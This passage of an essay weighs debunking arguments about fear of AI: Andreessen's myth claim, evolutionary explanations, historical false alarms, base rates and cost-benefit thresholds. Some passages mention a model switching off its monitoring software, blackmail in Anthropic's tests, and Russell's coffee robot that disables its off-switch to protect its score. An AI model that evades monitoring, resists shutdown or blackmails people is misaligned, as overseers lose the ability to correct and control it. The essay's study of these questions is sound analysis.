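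The same is true of an AI researcher who chose her career because she loved *Terminator*. If she now worries because a model she was testing switched off the software monitoring it, the film explains why she became a researcher, but it doesn't explain the test result.

### A process that looks for danger

Andreessen's remarks about myth fit Kahane's form quite well. The warning account provides the causal premise, that people have the fear because warnings were handed down to them. To complete the argument, Andreessen also needs the epistemic premise, that the way warnings are handed down has nothing to do with whether a technology is dangerous.

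But the warning account makes that premise hard to defend. If communities kept these stories because listeners who heeded them escaped harm, then real dangers influenced which stories survived. A process that exists to detect danger tracks it at least roughly, just as the immune system responds to infection even though it also gives some people hay fever. Stronger evidence for the warning account therefore weakens the debunking argument.

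Andreessen's argument would be stronger if he had called the fear a by-product. People might fear robots because the idea of matter that can think unsettles them, as Berent proposes, or because a murderous machine makes an exciting film. Either cause would produce the fear whether or not robots were dangerous, so either is much more like Joyce's pill than the cause Andreessen gives.

Andreessen could reply that "roughly" allows for many errors. Under the smoke-detector principle, an alarm can be useful even if it is wrong most of the time. Stories that made people equally wary of every new technology would have kept some of them from harm without helping anyone tell a dangerous technology from a safe one. The experiments on retelling also suggest that people pass on alarming claims whether or not they are accurate. These are fair points, but each makes the stories less like a warning system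 and more like uninformative talk that people enjoy. If Andreessen relies on them, he gives up much of his claim that the stories have an "evolutionary purpose".

### An alarm in the wrong place

The best reply on Andreessen's behalf is that an instinct that evolved in one environment may fail in another. A taste for sweet things helped our ancestors find ripe fruit, but now it draws people to doughnuts. Similarly, a fear could have tracked danger for a hundred thousand years and still be no evidence about whether software is dangerous.

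*Irrational AI-nxiety*, a psychologist's 2017 article in Quillette, applies this idea to AI. Before there were courts and police, strangers might rob or kill you, so natural selection favoured people who became wary at small signs of outsiders, such as tracks or an abandoned camp. Signs of capable outsiders should have made them warier still. The tracks of twenty people are more frightening than those of one, and a sophisticated weapon is more frightening than a fishing pole. A powerful AI seems like a very capable stranger, so it provokes the same wariness.

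The article offers aliens and ghosts as evidence. People imagine that aliens will cross the galaxy to abduct them, and that ordinary people become determined psychopaths when they die. The article compares the fear of AI to the sweaty palms that visitors get on the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, which is perfectly safe. It argues that human minds evolved in a past that had no safe glass walkways "or benign AIs".

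Fear of the glass walkway above a canyon is a good example of a false alarm, but we know it is false only because engineers have tested the glass. Without that knowledge, a visitor would be sensible to stay off the walkway. The phrase "benign AIs" assumes that the AIs are harmless, which is what people disagree about.

Instincts in an environment they aren't suited to can also miss dangers. People have little instinctive fear of guns or electrical outlets, for example. So if our instincts are badly matched to modern technology, feeling calm about AI is no more reliable a guide than feeling afraid of it.

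The article does argue directly for calm, on the grounds that people will shape the character of AI as they shaped that of dogs. This argument doesn't depend on where the fear comes from, so it has to be judged separately. But breeders had thousands of years, and they could see which dogs bit. The article also said that the kind of AI that resembles a nervous system could do almost nothing. That reassurance no longer holds, because today's language models are artificial neural networks.

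### What a story is worth

We can use the likelihood ratio from the earlier example of the animal that had to tell snakes from sticks to measure how closely stories track danger. Here, the ratio is the share of dangerous technologies that attract rebellion stories, divided by the share of harmless ones that do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people tell rebellion stories about 90 percent of dangerous technologies and 60 percent of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. Suppose also that a woman puts the chance that a new technology is dangerous at 2 percent before she learns whether people tell such stories about it. This is her *prior*, the probability she assigns before considering the evidence. Among 1,000 such technologies, she would expect the following:

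| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a rebellion story | 18 | 588 | 606 |
| Has no rebellion story | 2 | 392 | 394 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Now she learns that people tell rebellion stories about the technology. Of the 606 technologies with a story, 18 are dangerous, so her estimate should rise to about 3 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the table:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

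Her old odds were 2 to 98. Multiplying by 1.5 makes them 3 to 98, which is 3 chances in 101.

If people tell these stories equally often about dangerous and harmless technologies, the ratio is 1 and her estimate stays at 2 percent. A successful debunking argument can achieve no more than this. Somebody who went from 2 percent to 40 percent after a weekend of robot films would have to return to 2 percent, but he would need some other reason to go lower.

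To use the stories as a reason to dismiss the danger, one would have to show that people tell them more often about harmless technologies than about dangerous ones. If the two percentages were swapped, so that 60 percent of dangerous technologies and 90 percent of harmless ones had stories, hearing a story would lower the woman's estimate to about 1.3 percent. This could be the case, since storytellers like machines that move and talk, while asbestos and leaded petrol did their damage quietly. But two examples don't establish a pattern, and Andreessen doesn't try to establish one. To do so, he would need to know how past alarms turned out.

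The arithmetic can also mislead people who take the stories seriously. A man who has seen ten films about murderous machines, and multiplies his odds that the danger is real by 1.5 for each, would go from 2 percent to 54 percent without learning anything about AI. He would be wrongly treating the films as independent evidence. Most of the screenwriters had seen one another's films, so each film after the first should barely change his estimate.

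### After the inspection

Even a story that carries some information can become useless once somebody has examined the technology. Suppose that storytellers respond only to whether a technology acts by itself. Of 1,000 technologies, 300 act by themselves, and 15 of those are dangerous. Of the other 700, 5 are dangerous. People tell rebellion stories about 80 percent of the technologies that act by themselves and 20 percent of the rest, whether or not they are dangerous.

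Of the 380 technologies that have a story, 13 are dangerous. Someone who knows only that a technology has a story should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it is dangerous from 2 percent to 3.4 percent, so the story is some evidence of danger.

His colleague has looked at the machine and seen that it acts by itself, so her estimate should be 15 in 300, or 5 percent. If she then hears that there is a story about it, the group narrows to 240 technologies, of which 12 are dangerous, which is still 5 percent. Statisticians say that her inspection *screens off* the story, because the story was only a clue that the machine acts by itself, and she has already seen that it does.

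Her inspection made her more worried than the story alone would have. If she had found that the machine does not act by itself, her estimate would have dropped to 0.7 percent, and the story would not have affected that figure either.

A story remains useful as evidence if it records something that an inspection would miss. The islanders of Simeulue could have studied the sea for most of the twentieth century without seeing a tsunami like the one in 1907, so their grandparents' account remained valuable. The rebellion stories record no such observation of AI. Mary Shelley, Karel Čapek and James Cameron had never seen an advanced AI when they wrote their stories, and people who test AI systems today know far more about how they behave.

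These writers may have understood the makers better than the machines. In *Frankenstein*, an ambitious man doesn't think about what he is making until it opens its eyes. A laboratory test of an AI system wouldn't detect that fault in the people who built it, but people can also examine the makers directly, by comparing what a company promised with what it did.

### Apes, elephants and machines

Some sceptics trace the fear to human biology instead of myth. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people expect AI to seize power because, among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals to gain social dominance and so to have more offspring. People therefore tend to confuse being intelligent with wanting to dominate.

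Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. On this definition, intelligence doesn't supply the goal, and it doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Animals have an instinct to survive because natural selection built it into their nervous systems. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no such instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

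Zador and LeCun suggest that if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, we might associate intelligence with cooperation. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates. Orangutans mostly live alone. They conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They still expect people to use AI as a weapon and some workers to lose out. But they write that even in a war between robot armies, humans would command the robots.

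This is a better debunking argument than Andreessen's. The social life of apes is no guide to how software behaves, so a fear that came from it would be unfounded. The weak point is the claim that the fear does come from it. Nobody has shown that the people who most firmly link intelligence with dominance are also the most afraid of AI, and comparing species can't show this.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that AI has no drive to survive or dominate, which is about AI and not about the people who fear it. If that claim is true, a robot takeover is unlikely whatever made people expect one, but if it is false, our shared ancestry with apes gives us no reason to feel safer.

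### Fetching the coffee

The best-known reply shares the premise that intelligence doesn't come with a goal. Nick Bostrom, for one, has argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. But a machine might still seek power as a means to some other end. Someone who wants to cure malaria, someone who wants to win an election and someone who wants to open a restaurant will all begin by raising money, without needing an instinct for it.

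The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008 about a robot that plays chess. He thought that unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire more resources, because both would help it win more games. Bostrom later used the term *instrumental convergence* for the general idea that agents with very different final goals would adopt many of the same intermediate ones.

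Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, made this point to Zador and LeCun in an online debate after their article appeared. His example was a robot that fetches coffee. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the robot scores 1 point for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else, and there is a 5 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. It can disable the switch first, but that takes time and leaves a 1 percent chance that the coffee comes too late. The robot scores 0.95 on average if it leaves the switch alone and 0.99 if it disables it. A robot that always picks the higher score will therefore disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death or desire for power.

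LeCun answered that engineers would have to be remarkably incompetent to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that they could add new ones as problems appeared. In the example, they could take off 0.1 points for touching the switch. Disabling it would then score only 0.89, so the robot would leave it alone. But the penalty covers only what the engineers thought of. If the robot could lock the door of the room where the switch is just as quickly, it would score 0.99 again.

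So the two sides disagree about how much engineers can foresee and correct before it is too late, and their disagreement no longer depends on evolution. Russell also makes a strong assumption in his robot example, that a machine compares every available plan and picks the one with the highest score. Melanie Mitchell objects that people sent out for coffee don't behave like this, which is a reason to doubt that all capable systems will.

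Language models also complicate Zador and LeCun's argument. These systems didn't evolve, but they learned from text written by people, who did, and much of that text is about ambition, rivalry and staying alive. A model could imitate that behaviour without having the instinct behind it. The blackmail in Anthropic's tests may be an example, if the company is right about where the model learned it.

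### What guests say on a podcast

Arguments about the origins of the fear seem fairly rare when well-informed people discuss AI at length. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of long interviews whose guests have included Andreessen and many AI researchers and executives. They had language models break down what the guests said about AI risk into premises and conclusions, then grouped similar arguments. The study dates from December 2025, but the counts below come from a September 2026 revision.

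The study lists 101 uses of optimistic arguments about human extinction. In only two of them, two speakers argue that fiction and culture taught people to fear AI. According to this argument, a century of stories about robot takeovers has made a takeover seem like the logical next step, and people also think robots are more intelligent than they are. Another speaker attributes the fear to status anxiety among clever men whom AI might outshine, and another compares it to a new religion, which brings the total to four of the 101 uses.

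Optimists much more often talked about AI itself. Their most common argument, used ten times, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. They argued eight times that the danger comes from human misuse, and six times that AI lacks evolved drives, which is Zador and LeCun's point.

Andreessen's case depends on the pessimists' fear coming from stories, so their arguments are also informative. Of 115 uses of pessimistic arguments, four followed the pattern of *Terminator* or *Frankenstein*, in which machines become hostile and attack their makers. In fourteen, guests argued that a very capable AI with the wrong goals would harm people while pursuing those goals, often because it sought resources or its own survival. If these guests first got their fear from films, most of them now support it with a different argument.

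That is possible. People don't always know why they believe something, and an interview can't reveal what a guest would have thought if nobody had made *Terminator*. Podcast guests also aren't typical of the public, and language models may have sorted some of the arguments wrongly. But the study does show what a critic of these particular people would have to answer. When Truong and colleagues compared pairs of opposing arguments about extinction, they found that the two sides first disagreed over a claim about cause and effect in about 40 percent of cases, over a forecast in about 26 percent, and over a judgement of value in only 11 percent.

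### Why optimists are optimistic

Optimism about AI has causes too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and he stands to make a great deal of money if governments leave them alone. A critic could use this to debunk his view, arguing that he believes AI is safe because he profits from AI, that his firm's profits don't depend on whether AI is safe in the long run, and that his belief is therefore unjustified. This argument has the same weakness as the argument from Prometheus. Andreessen has given reasons for his view, and his financial interest doesn't make those reasons any better or worse.

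Andreessen is quicker to explain his opponents' views by their motives than to accept such explanations of his own. He calls some of them a cult and says that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers". To describe developers who warn about their own products, he borrows John von Neumann's remark about Oppenheimer, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. He admits that attacking people's motives isn't sufficient, but Alan Jacobs noted drily that he seemed to think it necessary. Jacobs also followed the link behind one claim that people were being paid to attack AI, and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns.

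Commercial interest doesn't even reliably produce optimism. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply published a week after the essay by an investor at the venture capital firm Point Nine, agrees with everything Andreessen says about the benefits of AI and adds that the firm is excited to invest in it. But it accuses Andreessen, an investor with much the same interest in AI, of psychoanalysing people who worry about it instead of answering them, and comes to the opposite conclusion, that the risk must be taken seriously.

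Wishful thinking is a more general explanation. In a 1980 study, the psychologist Neil Weinstein found that college students on average thought they were less likely than their classmates to suffer various misfortunes, which can't be true of most of them. In six of the 115 uses, pessimists on the podcast made the related argument that people neglect AI safety out of complacency or denial, so they explained away the other side's beliefs about as often as optimists did.

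By Kahane's standard, wishful thinking is easier to discredit than an inherited warning, because a belief's pleasantness has no connection with its truth, whereas a warning system has at least some connection with danger. But it is hard to tell who is thinking wishfully. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer may be indulging a wish, or may have read the research. The misfortunes in Weinstein's study were also personal, and people can be optimistic about their own prospects while expecting the worst for everyone else.

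Motives do matter when we have to rely on somebody's word. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an investor would publicly call AI safe 95 percent of the time if it were safe, and 90 percent of the time if it weren't. His reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, in favour of safety, so it is very weak evidence. If he instead says that AI is dangerous, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.05, or 2, in favour of danger. His warning is stronger evidence than his reassurance because he had a reason not to give it.

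A warning from the head of an AI company is harder to judge. It might lose him sales, but he might also gain from rules that keep out competitors, as Andreessen alleges, or from making his product sound powerful. Unless listeners know whether the likely gain or loss is larger, they can't tell whether the warning goes against his interests, and they would do better to ask him for evidence that other people can check.

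## How often have alarms about new technologies been right?

Even when listeners can't tell whether a warning serves the speaker's interests, they can ask how often such warnings have come true. Some people who dismiss the alarm about AI cite a long list of cases to argue that the public has panicked about nearly every new technology and has nearly always been wrong. Others reply with their own long list, including asbestos and leaded petrol, where scientists gave early and accurate warnings and governments took decades to act.

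### Jazz, radio and colour television

Andreessen claims that every important technology sets off a moral panic, and he cites the Pessimists Archive, a website that reprints old newspaper warnings about things that now seem harmless. Bored Panda's *Fear Of Old Things When They Were New* shows some of these warnings. In 1926, a Montreal paper blamed films, radio, cars and popular fiction for pupils' poor concentration. The following year, a professor who had examined thousands of mummies blamed jazz for a decline in people's health. In an endorsement listed by the archive, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wonders whether statements about human extinction will appear there once the alarm over AI has died down.

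The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term "moral panic" in 1972 with a book about the British reaction to fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. In his account, people come to see a group or a thing as a threat to society's values, editors and politicians denounce it, and the concern eventually fades. An observer can see all this without knowing how dangerous the thing is. But "panic" also implies that people are overreacting, which nobody can know without knowing the size of the danger. So calling the reaction to AI a moral panic isn't evidence that the danger is small.

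*Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) treats alarms about technology as appeals to fear, in which a speaker describes a frightening outcome and concludes that only a restriction can prevent it. In its main example, campaigners claim that violent entertainment makes children violent and that governments should therefore restrict it. The argument fails if the entertainment has no such effect, or if the restriction wouldn't prevent the violence. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, worries that fears like this lead governments to adopt a strict *precautionary principle*, under which they restrict a technology until somebody shows that it is safe. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the same criticism to warnings about AI.

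Thierer also gives warnings about cyberattacks as an example of exaggerated threats. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. The attack did harm, but far less than the "digital Pearl Harbor" that some American officials had predicted. An alarm can be right about the kind of danger but wrong about its size, so we can't always classify alarms as simply true or false.

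### Rolling the boulder

In 1941, the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared the way many of them listened to the way an alcoholic drinks. Many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play, as Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, points out. Amy Orben, a psychologist, argues that the same worry returns with each new technology, and names the cycle after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill for ever. It has four stages:

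1. *Panic creation:* A new technology takes up more and more of children's time. People link it to some worrying trend, such as rising violence, and assume that it affects all children in the same way.
2. *Political outsourcing:* Politicians win attention by taking up the worry, and ask scientists to find the answer.
3. *Wheel reinvention:* The scientists have no theory left over from the last technology, so they start again. They first ask whether the technology harms children in general, and only later ask which children and which uses.
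4. *No progress, new panic:* The research is too slow to guide policy. A newer technology arrives, and everyone starts worrying about that instead.

In the 1950s, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, a Senate subcommittee investigated, and restrictions followed. Teenage violence continued, and people later blamed it on video games.

This history doesn't show that the fears were baseless. According to Orben, evidence never settled any of these worries, and the public moved on. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper about psychologists' fear of technology, goes further, claiming that early concerns repeatedly prove exaggerated and then inaccurate once most people use a technology. But if parents stopped worrying about radio only because television had arrived, their change of mind is weak evidence about whether radio was harmful.

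Orben's examples are also mostly media that children use in their spare time, so they are weak evidence about chemicals or weapons. She expects inventors to produce harmful technologies eventually, and wants faster research so that governments can catch them in time. She cites the technology scholar David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, society depends on it too much to change it easily.

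### Asbestos, lead and CFCs

The cases that the European Environment Agency (EEA) has collected fit Collingridge's argument well. Harremoës, Gee and colleagues edited the first volume, *Late lessons from early warnings*, for the agency in 2001, and a second followed in 2013. Contributors to the first volume had to find the first credible scientific warning of each hazard and describe what regulators did about it.

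Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned about asbestos dust in 1898. Britain banned the last kind still in use there in 1999. By then, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, hundreds of thousands of people had died from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by breathing in the fibres.

American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 because lead stopped engines from knocking. Public health experts objected almost at once, and several refinery workers died of lead poisoning the following year. The United States started to phase lead out in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. By then, exhaust fumes had exposed generations of children to lead, which damages the brain.

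Thomas Midgley, the engineer behind leaded petrol, also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators from about 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous ones. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut CFC production.

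For more than forty years after CFCs came into use, nobody warned that they could damage the ozone layer. A record that includes only alarms would leave out those years, when people missed a real danger.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

For the 2001 volume, the EEA's editors also looked for false alarms and asked industry representatives for examples, but found none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner searched more thoroughly for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, their chapter in the 2013 volume. They built on an earlier study (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) and collected 88 cases in which somebody had accused regulators of acting on a false alarm. Most came from a few books and articles that criticised health scares or environmental regulation.

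For a case to count as a real false alarm, a regulator had to have acted against a suspected risk. Later evidence also had to show, with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more), that the risk didn't exist. Only four cases passed. The verdicts in Hansen and Tickner's list add up as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
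| No regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critic looked at only one of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The figures don't mean that only 4 alarms in 88 are false. The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism is one of the most harmful false alarms of recent decades, because frightened parents left their children unvaccinated. Hansen and Tickner exclude it because no government stopped the vaccinations. But not all eleven cases excluded for this reason were false alarms. They include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

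There is also newer evidence on some of the undecided cases. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization by Ken Karipidis and colleagues found that mobile phones probably don't cause brain cancer. An alarm can also count as real even if it was exaggerated. Acid rain is on the list of real risks because it damaged some sensitive forests, mainly high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States, although a 1996 US government assessment found no known harm to most forests.

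Even so, the result should worry anybody who relies on lists of false alarms. Critics of regulation had picked these cases as examples of needless fear, but the danger was real in about a third of them, including global warming and lung cancer from secondhand smoke.

Only two of the four false alarms were about technologies: the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people, and the irradiation of food to kill germs. A third was about a crop disease. The fourth began in January 1976, when a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at an American army base, killing one. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, but a rare nerve disease was more common among the vaccinated,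 and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

Hansen and Tickner think the decision may still have been reasonable, because every previous new flu strain had caused a major epidemic. But they criticize how officials handled doubts. The committee never properly discussed one adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until the disease spread, which would have been a less harmful response to the same alarm.

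### What each collection leaves out

To know how far to trust the next alarm, we need a *base rate*, which here is the share of all alarms about new technologies that proved correct. Neither the Pessimists Archive nor the EEA can supply it, because each chose its cases partly by how they turned out.

The archive's founder, Louis Anslow, told Bored Panda that he started it because he was frustrated by cynicism about technology. He finds articles by searching newspapers that libraries and companies have scanned. Organisations support it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress", according to its website. Alan Jacobs asked where in the archive he could find the people who had predicted bad outcomes correctly. They aren't included, because they would defeat the archive's purpose.

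The EEA chose cases in the opposite way. For its first volume, it selected known hazards and asked whether people could have acted earlier, so it was bound to find warnings that deserved more attention.

Suppose, for illustration, that people had raised 1,000 alarms and 900 were false. The archive could fill its pages from the 900, and the EEA could fill two volumes from the other 100. If 900 had been true instead, both could still have found plenty of material, and the two collections might look much the same. *Techno-Optimism Archive* (Łukasik, 2026) documents the opposite mistake by gathering old press reports that promised new technologies would solve major social and political problems. It can't provide a base rate either, because Łukasik also picks examples of only one kind.

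Lists that people make from memory are also prone to *survivorship bias*, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that made it through some filter. Trains, electric light and telephones come to mind because people still use them. Many dangerous technologies are missing from such lists because people abandoned them. People stopped carrying passengers in hydrogen airships after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, and stopped selling radium tonics after users died.

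Some alarms cited as false also turn out to have been well founded. In a public debate on AI in 2023, Yann LeCun said that the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press because it feared losing control of its doctrine. Printed pamphlets helped Martin Luther break that control, so the fear LeCun described was accurate. Most people today are glad of the result, but they judge it by different values from those of a sixteenth-century bishop.

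An alarm can also look false because it is early. Anslow's example for AI is the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who he says was talking in the 1950s about machines causing mass unemployment and wiping out humanity. Neither has happened, but in 1910 someone could have said the same of Lucy Deane's asbestos warning, because the cancers take decades to develop.

To make a fair count, researchers would first choose technologies without knowing how they turned out, for example by taking a random sample of patents from 1900 to 1980. They would then search for alarms about each one and separately judge how much harm it did. They would also have to decide in advance who counts as raising an alarm, because it is easy to find one angry letter to a newspaper about almost anything.

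### When a warning works

Such a count would still list some of the best warnings as false alarms, because people who heed a warning and prevent the disaster may later conclude that there was never any danger.

One of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases is the claim, from a 1994 book, that the destruction of the ozone layer was a false alarm. They classified ozone destruction as a real risk. By then, scientists had measured the damage and worked out the chemical reactions behind it, so they could also calculate what would have happened without the agreement to cut CFCs. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues published a simulation of that scenario, in which about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. Nobody can observe that scenario, but the simulation is based on chemistry that scientists can test.

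The year-2000 bug is harder to judge. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. The US Department of Commerce estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion fixing the problem. On 1 January 2000, very little went wrong. In 2001, *Late lessons* named the bug as a possible false alarm for future study.

The economist John Quiggin later argued that much of the money had been wasted. Countries such as Italy and Russia, along with many small businesses and schools, had prepared far less but had few serious problems. If the bug had been as dangerous as the experts said, serious problems should have been common among them.

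Martyn Thomas, a computer scientist who had worked on the problem as a consultant, thought the danger was real and that engineers had found and repaired serious faults in time. Countries that spent little also benefited from other people's work, because software companies sold the corrected programs everywhere, and some of these countries depended less on computers. A few systems did fail. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them got wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

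Both sides may be partly right. Faults in banks and power companies could have been well worth fixing, while a school could have waited to see what broke. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare similar organisations that used the same software, only some of which had repaired it. Few people wanted to pay for such a study once the date had passed.

This paradox doesn't excuse every failed prediction. Someone who says that people prevented a disaster by heeding a warning has to show that they took action and that it would have worked, as the ozone scientists can.

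### A record without extinctions

The record has a different gap for predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be left to look back on a correct one. Every such prediction so far is therefore either false or still open, however good or bad the forecasters were.

Sceptics can still point out that humanity has survived every technology so far. A formula from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the *rule of succession*, turns such a record into an estimate. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen next time is

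(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

After 100 technologies and no extinctions, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next technology causes one at 1 in 102, or just under 1 percent. Laplace assumed that, before the first trial, every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The rule then weights each rate by how probable it makes a record of no extinctions, and takes the average.

By the same reasoning, the chance of getting through another 100 technologies is 101 in 201, or only about half. But these estimates depend on doubtful choices. If we count 1,000 past technologies instead of 100, the estimated risk from the next one drops to about 0.1 percent, and it isn't clear whether the steam engine counts as one technology or twenty. Laplace's starting assumption would also have given the first stone tool a 1 in 2 chance of wiping out humanity. And the rule treats all technologies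 as equally risky, including bicycles and hydrogen bombs.

Survivorship bias weakens the estimate further. Imagine 1,000 planets where each new technology has a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone, and another 1,000 where the chance is 5 percent. After 100 technologies, about 905 of the safer planets and 6 of the riskier ones still have people on them. Historians on all 911 will find that no technology has ever killed everyone on their planet. A historian on a riskier planet who concludes from this that technology is safe will be badly wrong, and she will find no evidence of her mistake in the planet's history.

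Philosophers disagree about what she should conclude. Some think the record gives her no evidence, because she could not have seen any other, so she should keep whatever estimate she had before she looked. On this view, even the 1 in 102 has no basis. Others think that because nearly all the surviving historians live on safer planets, she should conclude that she probably does too. The philosopher John Leslie supported this second view with a story about a man who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they had missed on purpose.

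Survivors can, however, observe smaller disasters. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, we would expect some to have killed a tenth of humanity, and none has done so in a single catastrophe. This is better evidence of safety than humanity's survival, but it is weaker evidence against a danger that would either do little harm or kill everyone. The world has also come close to nuclear war more than once.

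Survivorship doesn't excuse every failed prediction of doom. Around 1950, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, civilisation in ruins after a great loss of population, or a single world government. People could have survived to see either of the last two, but neither happened. Russell overlooked the possibility that rival states would keep their bombs without using them.

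### What is AI like?

Any estimate of AI's risk based on past technologies depends heavily on which ones we count as similar to AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 3 of 100 important technologies have each killed more than a million people. Laplace's rule gives the next one a 4 in 102 chance, or about 4 percent, of doing the same. But suppose only four of the 100 are like AI, and two of those four are among the deadly ones. The rule then gives AI a 3 in 6 chance, or 50 percent.

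Andreessen prefers a broad class and describes AI as a computer program like any other. In the 2023 debate, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier. His reply supports one argument for a broad class, which is that every technology seems unique to the people who fear it. A narrow class also makes it easier to pick only frightening comparisons, and with only four cases, one unusual case can change the result a lot.

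The argument for using a narrow class is that technologies differ in ways that affect how dangerous they are. We can't judge the danger of a laboratory that makes viruses more infectious from the safety of bicycles. People who fear AI compare it with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases because a single failure could reach the whole world, or with the arrival of Europeans in the Americas because one side had far greater capabilities. These comparisons also have weaknesses. Engineers designed nuclear weapons to destroy cities, and the Europeans had ambitions, whereas people disagree about whether an AI would have any.

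Comparing AI with past technologies is easier to defend if it shares the features that made them dangerous. Asbestos, lead and CFCs had spread around the world before anyone understood the full harm they did, and by then industries depended on them. AI resembles these materials in at least one important way, because companies are putting it into widespread use while researchers are still finding out how it behaves. It differs in that a company can take a model running on its own computers out of use within hours, while asbestos stays in the walls. But the company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

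It also helps to consider the different fears about AI separately. A parent who worries that a chatbot will ruin her son's concentration has predecessors in Orben's history, and can learn from how little came of the research on radio. Someone who worries about jobs can study what happened to handloom weavers. But few or no past technologies are closely comparable when the fear is that AI will kill everyone. People who want to know whether that fear is justified will learn more from the quick, specific research Orben asks for, carried out on AI systems themselves, than from old newspapers.

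## How should an alarm be weighed against direct evidence?

Anyone who tests AI systems for danger still has to decide what to do with the results, which depends on how probable the harm is and which responses are worthwhile. These are separate questions. Homeowners insure against fires they don't expect, and a person can think a disaster fairly likely and still oppose a ban because it wouldn't work. Andreessen confuses the two questions in his argument from myth, because he treats an exaggerated fear as a reason to reject the restrictions that frightened people ask for.

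The instinct to run from possible danger suits an antelope, which loses only a few mouthfuls of grass when it flees a harmless rustle. That instinct is a poor guide for a country deciding whether to halt a technology, because if the technology is useful, the country may lose medicines and income and may fall behind a hostile neighbour.

### What a response costs

Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and halves the chance of a loss of 100 units. If the chance of the loss is *p*, the measure saves 50*p* units on average, which is more than it costs only if *p* is above 2 percent. Spending the 1 unit would save an average of half a unit if *p* were 1 percent, and 2 units if it were 4 percent.

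This is the antelope's rule again. A measure that costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the risk of a loss *L* is worth taking when

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

Changing any of these numbers changes the answer:

| Response | Cost | Share of risk removed | Loss | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The measure in the example | 1 | Half | 100 | 2% |
| The same measure against a larger, irreversible loss | 1 | Half | 1,000 | 0.2% |
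| Halting the technology and giving up its benefits | 30 | All | 100 | 30% |
| A cheap partial measure | 0.1 | A tenth | 100 | 1% |

If one person puts the chance of the 100-unit loss at 3 percent and another puts it at 25 percent, both should still adopt the first measure and the cheap one, and both should refuse the halt. If the loss is 1,000 units, the halt becomes worthwhile above 3 percent, so their disagreement about the probability matters a great deal.

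### Buying time

When people can't undo a mistake, they may do better to wait until they know more. Suppose a technology would bring 10 units of benefit if it is safe and a permanent loss of 100 if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 5 percent. Launching it at once is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

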